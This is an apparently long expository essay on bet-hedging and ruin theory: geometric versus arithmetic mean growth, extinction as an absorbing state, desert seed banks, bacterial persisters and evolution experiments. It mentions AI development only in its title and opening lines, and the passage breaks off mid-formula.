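# When variance helps survival: bet-hedging, ruin and the pace of AI development

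## Growth, variance and states with no return

Biologists, gamblers and insurers have all had to work out whether more variance makes something last longer, and their answers seem to conflict. Evolutionary biologists describe lineages that survive because their members differ, such as plants whose seeds sprout in different years. In ruin theory, the branch of probability that insurers use to calculate their chance of going broke, a fortune that fluctuates more is likelier to hit zero, and a bankrupt firm can't try again. People arguing about how fast to develop AI now use the same vocabulary. Some present a crowd of competing developers as a hedge, and others treat human extinction as a state with no return.

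Much of the conflict comes from using the word "variance" for at least three things. Variety is difference among units that exist at the same time, such as seeds, colonies or firms. Fluctuation is variation over time in the growth of a whole lineage, population or fortune. Spread is how widely the possible results of a single decision differ. A merchant who divides a cargo among ten ships adds variety, which reduces the fluctuation in her yearly income. The spread on any one ship's voyage stays the same, since each ship still either arrives or sinks. Biologists use "bet-hedging" to mean a heritable strategy that gives up some average growth for steadier growth. It usually works as the merchant's plan does, by keeping variety to reduce fluctuation.

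### Two averages

Fluctuation slows long-run growth because growth multiplies. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares two lineages over six generations. In one, each parent leaves alternately 2 and 3 offspring; in the other, 1 and 4. Both have an arithmetic mean growth (the ordinary average of the growth factors) of 2.5, but one founder ends up with 216 descendants in the steadier lineage and 64 in the other. The geometric mean growth, the nth root of the product of n growth factors, is the constant factor that would give the same result as the varying ones. It is 2.449 for the steadier lineage and 2.0 for the other. A lineage with a geometric mean growth below 1 declines in the long run, whatever its arithmetic mean.

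Arithmetic mean growth describes the average over many parallel copies. Suppose a lineage starts at size 1, and a coin toss in each generation decides whether its size is multiplied by 1 or by 4. Across many such lineages, the average size after six generations is 2.5 to the sixth power, or about 244. The most common result, from three good generations and three bad, is a size of 64. One lineage in 64 gets six good generations in a row and reaches 4,096, and a few lucky cases like this pull the average far above the typical size.

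A short approximation links the two means. Write μ for the arithmetic mean of the growth factors, σ² for their variance and G for the geometric mean. Then

ln G ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²).

The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm around μ. Deviations above and below the mean cancel on average, but their squares do not. The squared term is negative because a logarithm curves downward, so a bad year lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large good year raises it. For the factors 2 and 3 the approximation is almost exact, at 2.450. For 1 and 4 it gives 2.09 where the true figure is 2.0, so it overestimates the growth of strongly fluctuating lineages. Stearns reports that Young and Trent tested five such approximations in 1969 on 233 series of stock values, and all five had errors well under 1%.

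In extreme cases the approximation is useless and the exact product is needed. Yasui (2022) points out in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* that a single generation with no surviving offspring makes the whole product zero, however good the other generations were.

### Dry years and wet years

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, work through an example that Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann published in 1987. An annual plant lives where each year is equally likely to be dry or wet, and every plant gets the same weather. The plants cannot sense which kind of year is coming. Four hereditary types compete. The dry-year specialist and the wet-year specialist each do very well in their own kind of year, and the generalist does tolerably in both. The mixed type produces both kinds of specialist, with each seed having a 44% chance of becoming a dry-year plant.

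| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed type | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The figures are relative. A score of 1 might stand for 100 seeds, since the constant cancels when one type competes with another. The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean but loses in the long run to both the generalist and the mixed type. If the mixed type and the wet-year specialist started in equal numbers, the mixed type would outnumber the specialist by about 14 to 1 after a century with fifty dry and fifty wet years.

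The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four and still beats both specialists. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging. Every individual does moderately well in all conditions, which reduces the variation in its results, here to zero. The mixed type is a diversified bet-hedger. Its dry-year figure of 0.776 is an average over the 44% of its plants that flourish and the 56% that do poorly. In a wet year, the 56% flourish and the 44% do poorly.

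Starrfelt and Kokko express the year-to-year variance of a type's average success as the variance one individual faces multiplied by the correlation in success between two individuals of the type in the same year. For either specialist that correlation is 1, because all its plants thrive or suffer together. The variance of the wet-year specialist's average success therefore equals its full individual variance, 0.040. A single plant of the mixed type faces slightly more variance, about 0.042, but the correlation between two such plants is only about 0.01. The variance of the mixed type's average success is therefore about 0.0004, roughly a hundredth of the wet-year specialist's.

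The value of spreading risk depends on how often failures happen together. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate this with a mother who lays two eggs, either in one nest or in two, where each nest floods with probability one half. Either way, she has one surviving offspring on average. With one nest she ends up with none or two, while with two nests she has a one-in-two chance of exactly one. In a large population, spreading the eggs gives almost no advantage, because the floods strike nests independently and the failures and successes of thousands of one-nest mothers already balance. If building a second nest even slightly reduced the average number of surviving offspring, that would be enough for selection to remove the habit.

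Patchy rain also reduces the benefit of mixing seed types. If a quarter of the ground is dry in some years and three quarters in others, rather than all of it being dry or wet together, the correlation between plants of one specialist type drops from 1 to 1/4. The best share of dry-year seeds in the mix falls from 0.44 to about 0.30. The best mix then grows only about 0.3% a year faster than the wet-year specialist, compared with 2.7% when all the plants get the same weather. Variety helps most when units would otherwise fail together, and only if the added units fail at different times.

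### A random walk above a floor

None of the four plant types ever has a year with zero offspring, so the table shows which type wins but not whether any dies out. Describing extinction requires the idea of an absorbing state, which a system cannot leave once it enters. Extinction is the standard example, and *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* treats a population size of zero as a state with no transition back to positive numbers. Bankruptcy is another example, at least for a gambler who cannot borrow.

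Because growth multiplies, it is easier to follow the logarithm of size, where growth adds. In an example without chance from *Stochastic population models* (Engen, 2011), a population of 1,000 that shrinks by 1% a year falls by the same amount each year on the logarithmic scale and reaches one individual after 687 years. Real growth factors vary, so the logarithm follows a random walk instead of a straight line. In the version in *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020), it changes each generation by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random term that averages zero. The drift equals the logarithm of the geometric mean growth. If the drift is zero or negative, the population is certain to die out eventually.

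Positive drift leaves a chance of survival without guaranteeing it. Let m be the drift per year, s the standard deviation of the yearly change in log size (the fluctuation), and x the starting distance above the floor in log units. If extinction means falling to one individual, a population of 1,000 starts at x = ln 1000, about 6.9. The ruin probability, the chance of ever reaching the floor, is

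exp(−2mx/s²).

A walk that starts x + y above the floor has to fall a distance y before it can fall the remaining x, and its later steps don't depend on its earlier ones. So the chance of falling x + y is the chance of falling x times the chance of falling y, which means the chance of falling x must have the form exp(−kx). We can find k because today's chance of eventual ruin must equal the average of next year's chances over all the places the walk might reach. With normally distributed steps, that average is today's value times exp(−km + k²s²/2), which equals today's value when k = 2m/s². If the drift m is zero or negative, no positive k works and ruin is certain. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) gives the same result as a survival probability, one minus the exponential, with the fluctuation s set to 1. The formula is exact for a walk that moves continuously, but it slightly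 overstates the danger for yearly jumps.

With a drift of 0.02, or typical growth of about 2% a year, a starting population of 1,000 has a ruin probability of 0.1% at s = 0.2 and about 18% at s = 0.4. Doubling the fluctuation raises the ruin probability to its fourth root, which is a large increase when the probability is small. Increasing the starting population lowers the risk more slowly than reducing the fluctuation does. At s = 0.4, a population of a million still has a 3% chance of dying out.

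This comparison understates the harm fluctuation can do, because it holds the drift fixed while s doubles. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, gives the long-run growth rate as the mean growth rate minus half the variance, which is the continuous-time version of the approximation for ln G. Suppose the expected size of the population grows at 4% a year in both cases. With s = 0.2 the drift is still 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, but with s = 0.4 it is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. Ruin goes from a one-in-a-thousand chance to a certainty, and the population takes about 170 years on average to die out, even though its expected size, averaged over all possible histories, keeps growing at 4% a year. Anyone who claims that more variance helps or harms survival therefore has to say what stays fixed as the variance rises.

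### Horizons, hazards and where the floor lies

Never being ruined is a severe standard, and most decisions concern survival over a set period, called the horizon. *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010) includes the formula for the probability of ruin before a given date. For the population with s = 0.4 and a drift of 0.02, the formula gives about 3% within a hundred years and 17% within a thousand, compared with 18% over all time.

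These figures also show that the hazard, the chance per year of entering the absorbing state, changes with age. It starts near zero, since a population of 1,000 needs time to fall to the floor. The second century is more dangerous than the first, with an extra 5 percentage points of ruin. After that the hazard falls back towards zero, because most surviving populations have grown far above the floor. By contrast, under a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero.

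In nature a population cannot keep growing away from the floor for ever. Lande's model caps its size at the number the habitat can carry, and under that ceiling extinction comes eventually even when the drift is positive. The useful measure is then the average time to extinction. By his formula, a population that starts at a ceiling of 1,000 with a drift of 0.02 lasts about 50,000 years on average if s = 0.2 and about 580 years if s = 0.4.

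Lande also separates two sources of chance, which again differ in whether failures are correlated. When individuals die or breed by independent luck, the average time to extinction rises almost exponentially with the population ceiling, because independent luck averages out in a large population. When a bad year affects everyone, the time rises only as a power of the ceiling. Shared bad years are therefore the greater danger for large populations with positive drift.

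Where to put the floor is partly a choice. Conservation agencies often worry about a population falling to some small number well above one, which ecologists call quasi-extinction. Raising the floor in the running example from one individual to 50 raises the ruin probability at s = 0.4 from 18% to 47%. Holmes, Sabo and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting*, use the random walk to forecast quasi-extinction. They found that ten years of population counts are too few to estimate the risk, because forecasts from such short records scattered across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A ruin probability quoted to the decimal place is therefore suspect when the drift was estimated from a short record.

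Crossing a floor can also be reversible. Under the "Parisian delay" in the insurance paper, a firm counts as ruined only if its reserves stay below zero for longer than a set time. This grace period multiplies the ruin probability by a factor below one. An extinct population cannot recover, so it has no equivalent grace period.

The random walk is a weaker model of small populations because it lets size take any value, whereas a population of three animals cannot become 2.4. Starrfelt and Kokko warn that in small populations the geometric mean no longer reliably predicts which type wins. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* uses models that count whole individuals to dispute the geometric mean's use as a guide to survival.

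### From Bernoulli's merchant to bet-hedging

Stearns traces the geometric mean to the Basel mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to decide when a merchant should buy insurance. In Bernoulli's example, Caius of St Petersburg has goods in Amsterdam that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred usually sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so Caius would never insure if he were maximizing his arithmetic mean wealth. Bernoulli instead compared the geometric means of Caius's total wealth with and without the policy. The two are equal when Caius has about 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo. He should insure only if he has less than that, because the same loss takes a larger share of a smaller fortune. Bernoulli also advised dividing goods exposed to danger into several portions, which is essentially diversified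 bet-hedging.

Biologists took up the same mathematics much later, partly from economics, as Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen acknowledged. In 1969 they described the random walk in log population size and showed that the arithmetic mean of the growth rate governs the expected size, while the smaller geometric mean governs extinction. Levien and colleagues credit the underlying idea to the gambling theorist John Kelly, who worked on repeated bets in 1956, though Bernoulli has the earlier claim. In 1974 John Gillespie argued that a type's gain from many offspring in good years does not make up for its loss in bad ones. The same year, Montgomery Slatkin described types whose offspring numbers vary less as hedging their bets.

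Slatkin's definition of bet-hedging required only equal average success with less variance. By 1987, Seger and Brockmann required a bet-hedger to sacrifice some average success for the lower variance. This stricter definition rules out some appealing cases. Starrfelt and Kokko cite a study of frogs in which females that spawned in several nests also had more offspring on average, so bet-hedging is hardly needed to explain the habit.

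Yasui finds the strict test too narrow, because the cost may exist in the genes without appearing in the animals a researcher measures. He cites a review in which only 12 of 103 studies gave strong evidence of bet-hedging. He would count as bet-hedging any strategy that raises geometric mean growth when conditions change unpredictably. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with both the orthodox definition and Yasui's looser one, and proposes a finer classification of how organisms respond to unpredictable conditions.

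## Desert plants that keep seeds in the soil

In many desert annuals, plants that live for a single season, only some seeds sprout when the rain comes. The rest lie dormant in the soil, in what ecologists call a seed bank, and sprout in a later year or die there. A seed that stays dormant in a good year misses the chance to leave many others, but it can survive a year in which every seedling dies. The dry-year and wet-year plants of the previous section never faced such a year. Dan Cohen's 1966 model of the seed bank is still the textbook case of diversified bet-hedging.

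### Cohen's model

Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set the model out in its simplest form. A year is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and all the plants get the same year. A fraction g of the seeds sprouts before the year has shown which kind it is. Each sprouted seed leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, and the plant dies either way. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s. (The letter s stood for a standard deviation in the previous section; here it is only the survival of dormant seeds.)

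The number of seeds is therefore multiplied by

(1 − g)s + gY in a good year, and by (1 − g)s in a bad year.

The drift weights the logarithms of these two factors by how often each kind of year occurs:

p ln[(1 − g)s + gY] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − g)s].

Sprouting slightly more seeds raises the first term and lowers the second. The best g is the point where the gain and the loss balance, which calculus gives as

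p(Y − s) / [(1 − g)s + gY] = (1 − p) / (1 − g).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in g leaves

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s).

The formula applies when pY is greater than s, meaning that a seed leaves more seeds on average by sprouting than by waiting. Otherwise no seed should sprout, and the population dwindles in the soil. When the yield is large, g is close to p, so a plant that meets good years 70% of the time should sprout about 70% of its seeds. A gambler who repeatedly stakes part of a fortune on a favourable bet faces nearly the same calculation.

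If p = 0.7, Y = 10 and s = 0.9, the best fraction is (7 − 0.9)/(10 − 0.9), or about 0.67. The table gives the yearly growth factors for this fraction and some others.

| Share of seeds sprouting | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 3.63 | 0.63 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| 67% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 4.99 | 2.71 |
| 95% | 9.55 | 0.045 | 6.70 | 1.91 |
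| 99.9% | 9.99 | 0.0009 | 6.99 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises all the way down the table, so sprouting every seed gives the highest average yield. The geometric mean peaks when 67% of seeds sprout and then falls. A lineage that sprouts 99.9% of its seeds has nearly the highest average yield but shrinks by about 40% a year in the long run.

A lineage that sprouts all its seeds every year dies out in its first bad year. The chance of at least one bad year in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. In the other 3% of cases, each original seed has ten billion descendants, which raises the average over all cases to 282 million. The lineage that sprouts 67% of its seeds each year turns one seed into about 21,500 in a typical decade of seven good years and three bad.

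Dormancy keeps a single total crop failure from wiping out the lineage. A bad year leaves 30% of the seeds alive, and one good year then multiplies them by seven. A long enough run of bad years could still exhaust a small seed bank. Applying the argument behind the previous section's ruin formula to these two growth factors gives a chance of less than one in 400 that a stock of 1,000 seeds ever falls below one seed.

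The advantage of dormancy depends heavily on bad years being total or nearly total failures. If a sprouted seed left 0.3 seeds on average in a bad year instead of none, the lineage would grow fastest if every seed sprouted, at about 3.5-fold a year, because good years would make up for the severe losses in bad ones. In this example, holding seeds back helps only if each sprouted seed leaves fewer than about 0.29 seeds on average in a bad year.

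No real population grows 2.7-fold a year for long, because crowding cuts the yield. A more realistic yield might be Y = 2. The best fraction to sprout then falls to 45%, and the population grows by only about 2% a year. If every seed sprouted, the number of seeds would multiply by 1.4 a year on average, but the chance of extinction within ten years would still be 97%.

In the Y = 10 example, a seed that sprouts leaves seven seeds on average, while one that waits has a 90% chance of surviving to the next year. Waiting therefore leaves fewer seeds on average that year, but the lineage benefits when some of its seeds wait, because they don't all die together.

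### What a forecast would be worth

Plants hedge in this model because they can't predict whether a year will be good or bad. With a perfect forecast, all of a lineage's seeds would sprout in good years and none in bad ones, and in the Y = 10 example the lineage would grow about 4.9-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Law and Xue point out that, on a logarithmic scale, this gap matches the Shannon entropy of the weather, a measure of its unpredictability, although the match is exact only when the yield is very large. A cue that predicts the year with partial reliability narrows the gap.

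A seed's age can be a cue for when to sprout. Law and Xue simulated good spells that lasted five years on average, separated by bad spells of about the same length. Seeds that had already waited about as long as a typical bad spell did better to sprout, and a lineage whose sprouting rate varied with seed age grew faster than one with the best constant rate. When they made each year's conditions independent of the year before, a seed's age did not help predict conditions and a constant rate was best.

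Plants can also spread their risk within a year by having seeds sprout at different times. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* models both how many seeds sprout in a given year and how many of those sprout early in the season. In the model, when most years are good, few seeds stay dormant, and the plant gains from having some seeds sprout late. When bad years are common, dormancy already provides most of the protection, so late sprouting is worth less.

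### Two decades of counting in the Sonoran Desert

The best field evidence comes from the Desert Laboratory on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, where ecologists have tracked winter annuals for decades. Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, used 22 years of these records for ten species. He measured each species' success in a given year as the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce multiplied by the number of seeds each survivor made. Species whose success varied more from year to year sprouted a smaller share of their seeds, as expected if dormancy is a hedge. The success of these species also tended to depend more on the season's rain.

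This comparison of ten species confirms the direction that the theory predicts and, unlike earlier work, uses data on the actual risks the plants faced. Venable called it a definitive test, which is probably too strong because the species may differ in many other ways.

Another possible explanation is that the dormant seeds need a better cue to sprout. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, call this predictive germination, in which seeds sprout when cues indicate good conditions, and allow that a species may combine it with hedging. But it can't be the whole explanation. When researchers exposed seeds of eight Sonoran species to many combinations of summer heat, summer rain, temperature and day length, usually fewer than half sprouted, and many living seeds did not sprout under any combination. The Desert Laboratory's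 *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports that in the field, too, a fraction of the seeds stays dormant even in favourable conditions.

In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable ran a stricter test of whether plants hold back the right number of seeds, using long-term records for 12 Sonoran species. They estimated the best germination fraction for each species from its own survival and seed production, and compared it with the fraction that sprouted. Models in which seedlings compete with their neighbours predicted the observed fractions well, while models without crowding, like Cohen's, predicted them poorly. Crowding matters because a seed that sprouts in a good year meets many rivals if the year before was also good, so its yield depends on what the other seeds have done. The best fraction is then the one that no rival type could beat by sprouting more or fewer seeds, which biologists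 call an evolutionarily stable strategy.

*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that three traits account for 90% of the variation among species in predicted germination fractions and 69% of the variation in observed ones. The traits are the survival of dormant seeds, how steeply yield rises with rain, and the baseline level of yield. Survival of dormant seeds has the largest effect on both fractions. Species whose seeds survive better in the soil sprout a smaller fraction of them, as Cohen's formula implies, because they lose less by waiting. But baseline yield has about twice as much effect on the observed fractions as the model predicts.

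### A dispute about evidence

Few other cases of bet-hedging have records like these. In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons published a review whose title called the empirical evidence for bet-hedging "elusive". He proposed grades of evidence. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies, describes them. The weakest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The case is stronger if researchers measure how much the relevant conditions vary, and show that variability in the trait is inherited and that its different forms differ in success. The most convincing evidence is either an experiment in which hedgers have higher geometric mean growth under fluctuating conditions, or a close match between the amount of hedging and the predicted best amount.

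The fly researchers place their evidence in the lower half of this scale. Strains from Finland and Kenya differ in how much individual flies vary in their attraction to light, and the difference persists in the laboratory. Light and temperature vary more in Finland than in Kenya. The researchers could only speculate about whether a fly's attraction to light affects how many offspring it leaves.

Claims about seeds are often weaker still. *Seed biology and regeneration niche of the threatened cold desert perennial* reports on *Ivesia webberi*, a rare plant of the Great Basin Desert in the western United States. Its seeds do not all sprout together, which the study suggests may indicate bet-hedging. The study also reports that the plant's seed bank may be transient, which in botany usually means that few seeds last beyond a year. If so, few seeds would remain to replace seedlings lost in a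 bad year. The uneven sprouting might still spread risk within a single spring, or it might be a response to varying conditions during that spring, which the study also mentions.

Short records are another problem. *Bet Hedging via Seed Banking in Desert Evening Primroses (Oenothera, Onagraceae)* examined two species in the wild with four years of data on plants and three on seeds, which gave two transitions over the full life cycle. The best germination fraction in Cohen's model depends mainly on how often bad years come, and two transitions provide almost no information about that frequency.

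Some tests for bet-hedging have also come out negative. Annual killifishes live in pools that dry out, and they survive the dry season as eggs in the mud. The eggs develop at different speeds, much as seeds sprout in different years, which could be a form of hedging. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found that this variation was not related to how unpredictable the fishes' home environments are.

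Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bet-hedging. Yasui's objection that a hedge's cost may be hidden in the genes applies here too, so a field worker who finds no loss of average success can't rule out a hedge. But a looser definition doesn't help with cases like the killifish, where the trait doesn't vary with the risk at all.

### Fungus spores in the laboratory

Simons's group supplied some of the strongest evidence for Cohen's model. *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (Graham, Smith and Simons, 2014) reports an experiment on a bread mould whose spores, like seeds, may germinate at once or stay dormant. The researchers let the share of dormant spores evolve under five regimes that differed in how often an unpredictable "bad year" came. They used 88 separately evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages, which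 began with a range of dormancy levels.

The two averages predict different outcomes in this experiment. If selection favours the highest arithmetic mean, spores should evolve no dormancy as long as bad years come less than half the time. If it favours the highest geometric mean, dormancy should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years. The final share of dormant spores was proportional to that frequency. Lineages that started with too little dormancy evolved more, and those that started with too much evolved less, which is hard to explain as a side effect of a general response to stress.

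The experiment shows that selection can produce the pattern in Cohen's model when experimenters create the model's conditions. The Sonoran records are better evidence of whether dormancy in a given wild species evolved through the same process.

A remaining puzzle is how hedgers survive long runs of good years. In the Y = 10 example, ten good years in a row multiply the ratio of the lineage that sprouts everything to the lineage that sprouts 67% by 35. Fifty would multiply it by tens of millions. In a habitat with limited room, the hedgers could disappear before a bad year in which hedging would have helped them. One proposed answer is that rare disasters favour lineages that cannot easily evolve their protection away. Raghu, Smith and Simons tested this with baker's yeast in *Avoiding dead ends* (2026). They gave eight yeast lines a heat shock about every 8 generations for roughly 100 generations,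 then about every 50 generations for another 100. They predicted that the rarer shocks would make heat tolerance harder to lose, and measured how much of it lines from each stage kept through 150 further generations without any shock.

### What a seed bank cannot cover

A seed bank protects a species against bad years that come and go, but it helps little when conditions get worse on average. William Cuello and colleagues used 30 years of records on ten Sonoran species to model the effects of future rainfall. According to the journal's summary (Ortiz-Ross 2025, *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*), all ten species became less abundant under the predicted rainfall, and the fall in average rainfall did more harm than the loss of reliability. When the researchers let each species switch at once to its ideal germination strategy, faster than any real plant could, some species gained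 a small advantage.

Cohen's formula reproduces the result. With a yield of 2, the best fraction of seeds to sprout is 45%, and the population grows by about 2% a year. Suppose good years then fall from 70% to 60% of the total. The population shrinks by about 8% a year if the plants keep sprouting 45% of their seeds, and by about 6% if they switch to the new best fraction, 27%. Raising the yearly survival of dormant seeds from 90% to 99% would help far more, bringing growth back to about 1% a year. Ortiz-Ross reports the same pattern from the full models, in which better survival of dormant seeds was often the trait that gave a species the most resilience. Species that made the most of wet years also did well, and better than those that used water efficiently.

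The strategy is also vulnerable because dormant seeds can all die at once. This can't happen in Cohen's model, where the same fraction of dormant seeds survives every year regardless of the weather. But real seeds share one patch of ground, and a plough, a building site, a long flood or an outbreak of fungus can kill the dormant seeds along with the seedlings. The growth factor is then zero, whatever fraction the plant held back. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the population has a 63% chance of meeting it within a century, regardless of g.

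Dormancy spreads a lineage's risk over time. To survive the loss of the soil itself, a lineage must also spread its seeds over space, to ground that the same event is unlikely to reach. Some plants do both. *Regeneration Strategies in Seed Plants* describes *Aethionema arabicum*, a small annual that makes two kinds of fruit. One opens and drops seeds that sprout quickly near the parent. The other stays closed and has wings that carry it further away, and its seed stays dormant for longer.

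## Microbes that switch between growth and dormancy

Some bacteria hedge against antibiotics much as desert annuals hedge against drought. Cells in a colony grown from a single founder share the same genes but don't all behave alike, and Levien and colleagues call such variation ubiquitous. A few cells grow slowly or not at all. A drug that mainly kills growing cells will kill most of the colony within hours, but some of the slow cells survive. Microbiologists call the survivors persisters.

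Persisters differ from resistant mutants, whose descendants inherit a genetic change that lets them keep growing in the drug. When a persister starts to grow again, its descendants are as vulnerable as the original colony was, and they include the same small share of persisters. In fast-growing *E. coli* that share is 0.0001%, or one cell in a million, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, so a population of a billion cells would contain about a thousand persisters.

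### Watching the survivors before the drug

For almost sixty years after the first report of persisters, nobody knew whether they differed from their neighbours before the drug came or only responded to it quickly. In 2004, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues answered the question for two mutant strains of *E. coli* in *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*. They used mutants because persisters in ordinary strains are too rare to find under a microscope. In one of the mutant strains, persisters are more than a thousand times as common as in ordinary strains.

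The researchers grew the cells in narrow grooves, so that the descendants of each cell formed a separate line. After several divisions they added the antibiotic ampicillin for about five hours, washed it out and looked for cells that started dividing again. Film from before they added the drug showed that these survivors had been growing slowly or not at all.

In the hipA7 strain, persisters form when the culture runs out of food, and they take about 14 hours to resume growth when food returns, compared with 40 minutes for the other cells. In the hipQ strain, some cells can become persisters at any time during growth. They divide about ten times more slowly than the rest and pass the slow state on for several generations. Ordinary *E. coli* appears to make both types. Only the hipQ type fits the theory of random switching well, since starvation triggers the hipA7 type.

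Slow growth before treatment may also be only part of why persister cells survive. Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, traced individual persisters and found several ways of surviving.

### How often to switch

In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler worked out how often cells should switch if they can't tell when conditions will change. In their model, the best switching rates match the rates at which the environment changes. If good conditions last 100 hours on average, about 1% of growing cells should become dormant persisters each hour.

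A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose growing cells multiply at a rate of 2 per hour on the logarithmic scale, which means doubling about every 21 minutes, and a fraction *a* of them turn into persisters each hour. Good conditions last T hours on average, and then a drug kills every growing cell. Switching has two effects on the logarithm of population size:

- During the good spell, the population loses about *a*T, because cells that switch stop contributing to growth.
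- When the drug arrives, only the persisters survive. They make up a share of about *a*/2 of the population, so the loss is ln(2/*a*).

The total loss per cycle is therefore *a*T + ln(2/*a*). Its slope with respect to *a* is T − 1/*a*, which is zero when *a* = 1/T. By the same reasoning, the rate at which persisters resume growth should match how often the drug goes away.

Kussell and Leibler also compared random switching with sensing, in which cells detect a change in their environment and respond to it. Random switching can do better when changes are rare, because maintaining the machinery for sensing uses resources all the time.

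Their result concerns growth in a population so large that it never dies out. Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, point out that such models measure success by growth over unlimited time and leave out how close a lineage came to extinction along the way, which matters in a small colony. The table shows the simplified model, with T = 100 hours, applied to a colony that crowding keeps at 1,000 cells, assuming that every persister survives the drug.

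| Share of cells switching per hour | Loss per cycle (log units) | Persisters in the colony, on average | Chance that the colony has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.7 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 6.3 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 6.6 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 13.0 | 50 | almost zero |

Growth is highest at a switching rate of 1%. But a colony that switches at this rate has a 0.7% chance of having no persisters each time the drug arrives, and so about a 49% chance of dying out over a hundred exposures. At 2%, that chance is less than 0.5%, but the higher rate reduces the lineage's potential size by about a quarter per cycle.

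Switching between growth and dormancy ten times too rarely reduces a microbe population's growth much less than switching ten times too often, but it is the worse mistake for a small colony's survival.

### Random switching evolves in the laboratory

Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues reported in 2009 that random switching could evolve from scratch. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes their design. Twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternated between still and shaken broth, spending three days in each. After each three-day round, the experimenters spread the cells on plates and discarded every colony that looked like the type that had founded the round. They then picked one colony at random from the most common new type to found the next round.

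At first the lines met this demand by mutation, with one new form replacing another. In the ninth round, two of the twelve lines produced cells that switched at random, so that a single genotype made both opaque and translucent colonies. The researchers sequenced one of these switchers and found nine mutations separating it from its ancestor. The last mutation was enough to cause the switching, but its advantage depended on the earlier ones.

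The rule of exclusion resembles a total crop failure in Cohen's model of the seed bank, because a line that produced nothing new would have left no descendants. But the failure came on schedule every three days, whereas droughts come at random. The experiment therefore shows that switching can evolve when cells constantly need to change, but gives less evidence on whether it evolves as insurance against events that may or may not happen. Starting each round from one colony also removed all rival types, which would rarely happen in nature.

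### Growing fastest and dying out least

Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, measured growth and extinction in the same simulated population. The environment switches at random between good and harsh spells, which each last one unit of time on average. Each cell is either fast or slow for life. In good spells, fast cells divide at a rate of 1 and slow cells at 0.2, and none die. In harsh spells, fast cells die at a rate of 1 and slow cells at 0.1, and none divide. Each lineage inherits a strategy, which is the chance that a newborn cell is fast. The model caps the population at 100 by removing a random cell whenever a birth would push it higher.

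A population grows fastest when about 80% of offspring are fast, but it is least likely to go extinct when almost none are. The table illustrates this difference with the average outcome for a full population of 100 after a harsh spell lasting 5 units of time. About one harsh spell in 150 lasts that long.

| Offspring of the fast type | Growth rate in a long good spell | Cells left after the harsh spell |
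|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 13 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 61 |

A population of only fast cells has no long-run growth, because it grows at a rate of 1 half the time and shrinks at a rate of 1 the other half. Including 20% slow cells reduces growth in good spells by a sixth but leaves about nineteen times as many cells after the long harsh spell, which improves both long-run growth and survival. Above 20%, adding slow cells still makes the population safer, but it lowers long-run growth because it reduces growth in good spells by more than it reduces losses in harsh ones.

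The researchers then let strategies mutate, with a chance of 0.001 at each birth. At a cap of 100, the average strategy settled between the two optima, with less growth than the best fixed strategy for growth but also less risk. With a higher cap it moved towards 80% fast offspring, and with a lower cap it moved towards safety. The same pattern appeared with a second set of rates, in which each type thrives in one environment and dies in the other. Growth was again highest with about 80% of one type, while extinction was rarest with an even mix. Populations had to be larger than before to come close to the growth optimum. The researchers suggest testing the prediction with bacteria, which nobody has done yet.

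They explain the effect of population size with a rough formula. The share of time a population spends with a given strategy is roughly proportional to

exp(Nμ) / (r + c),

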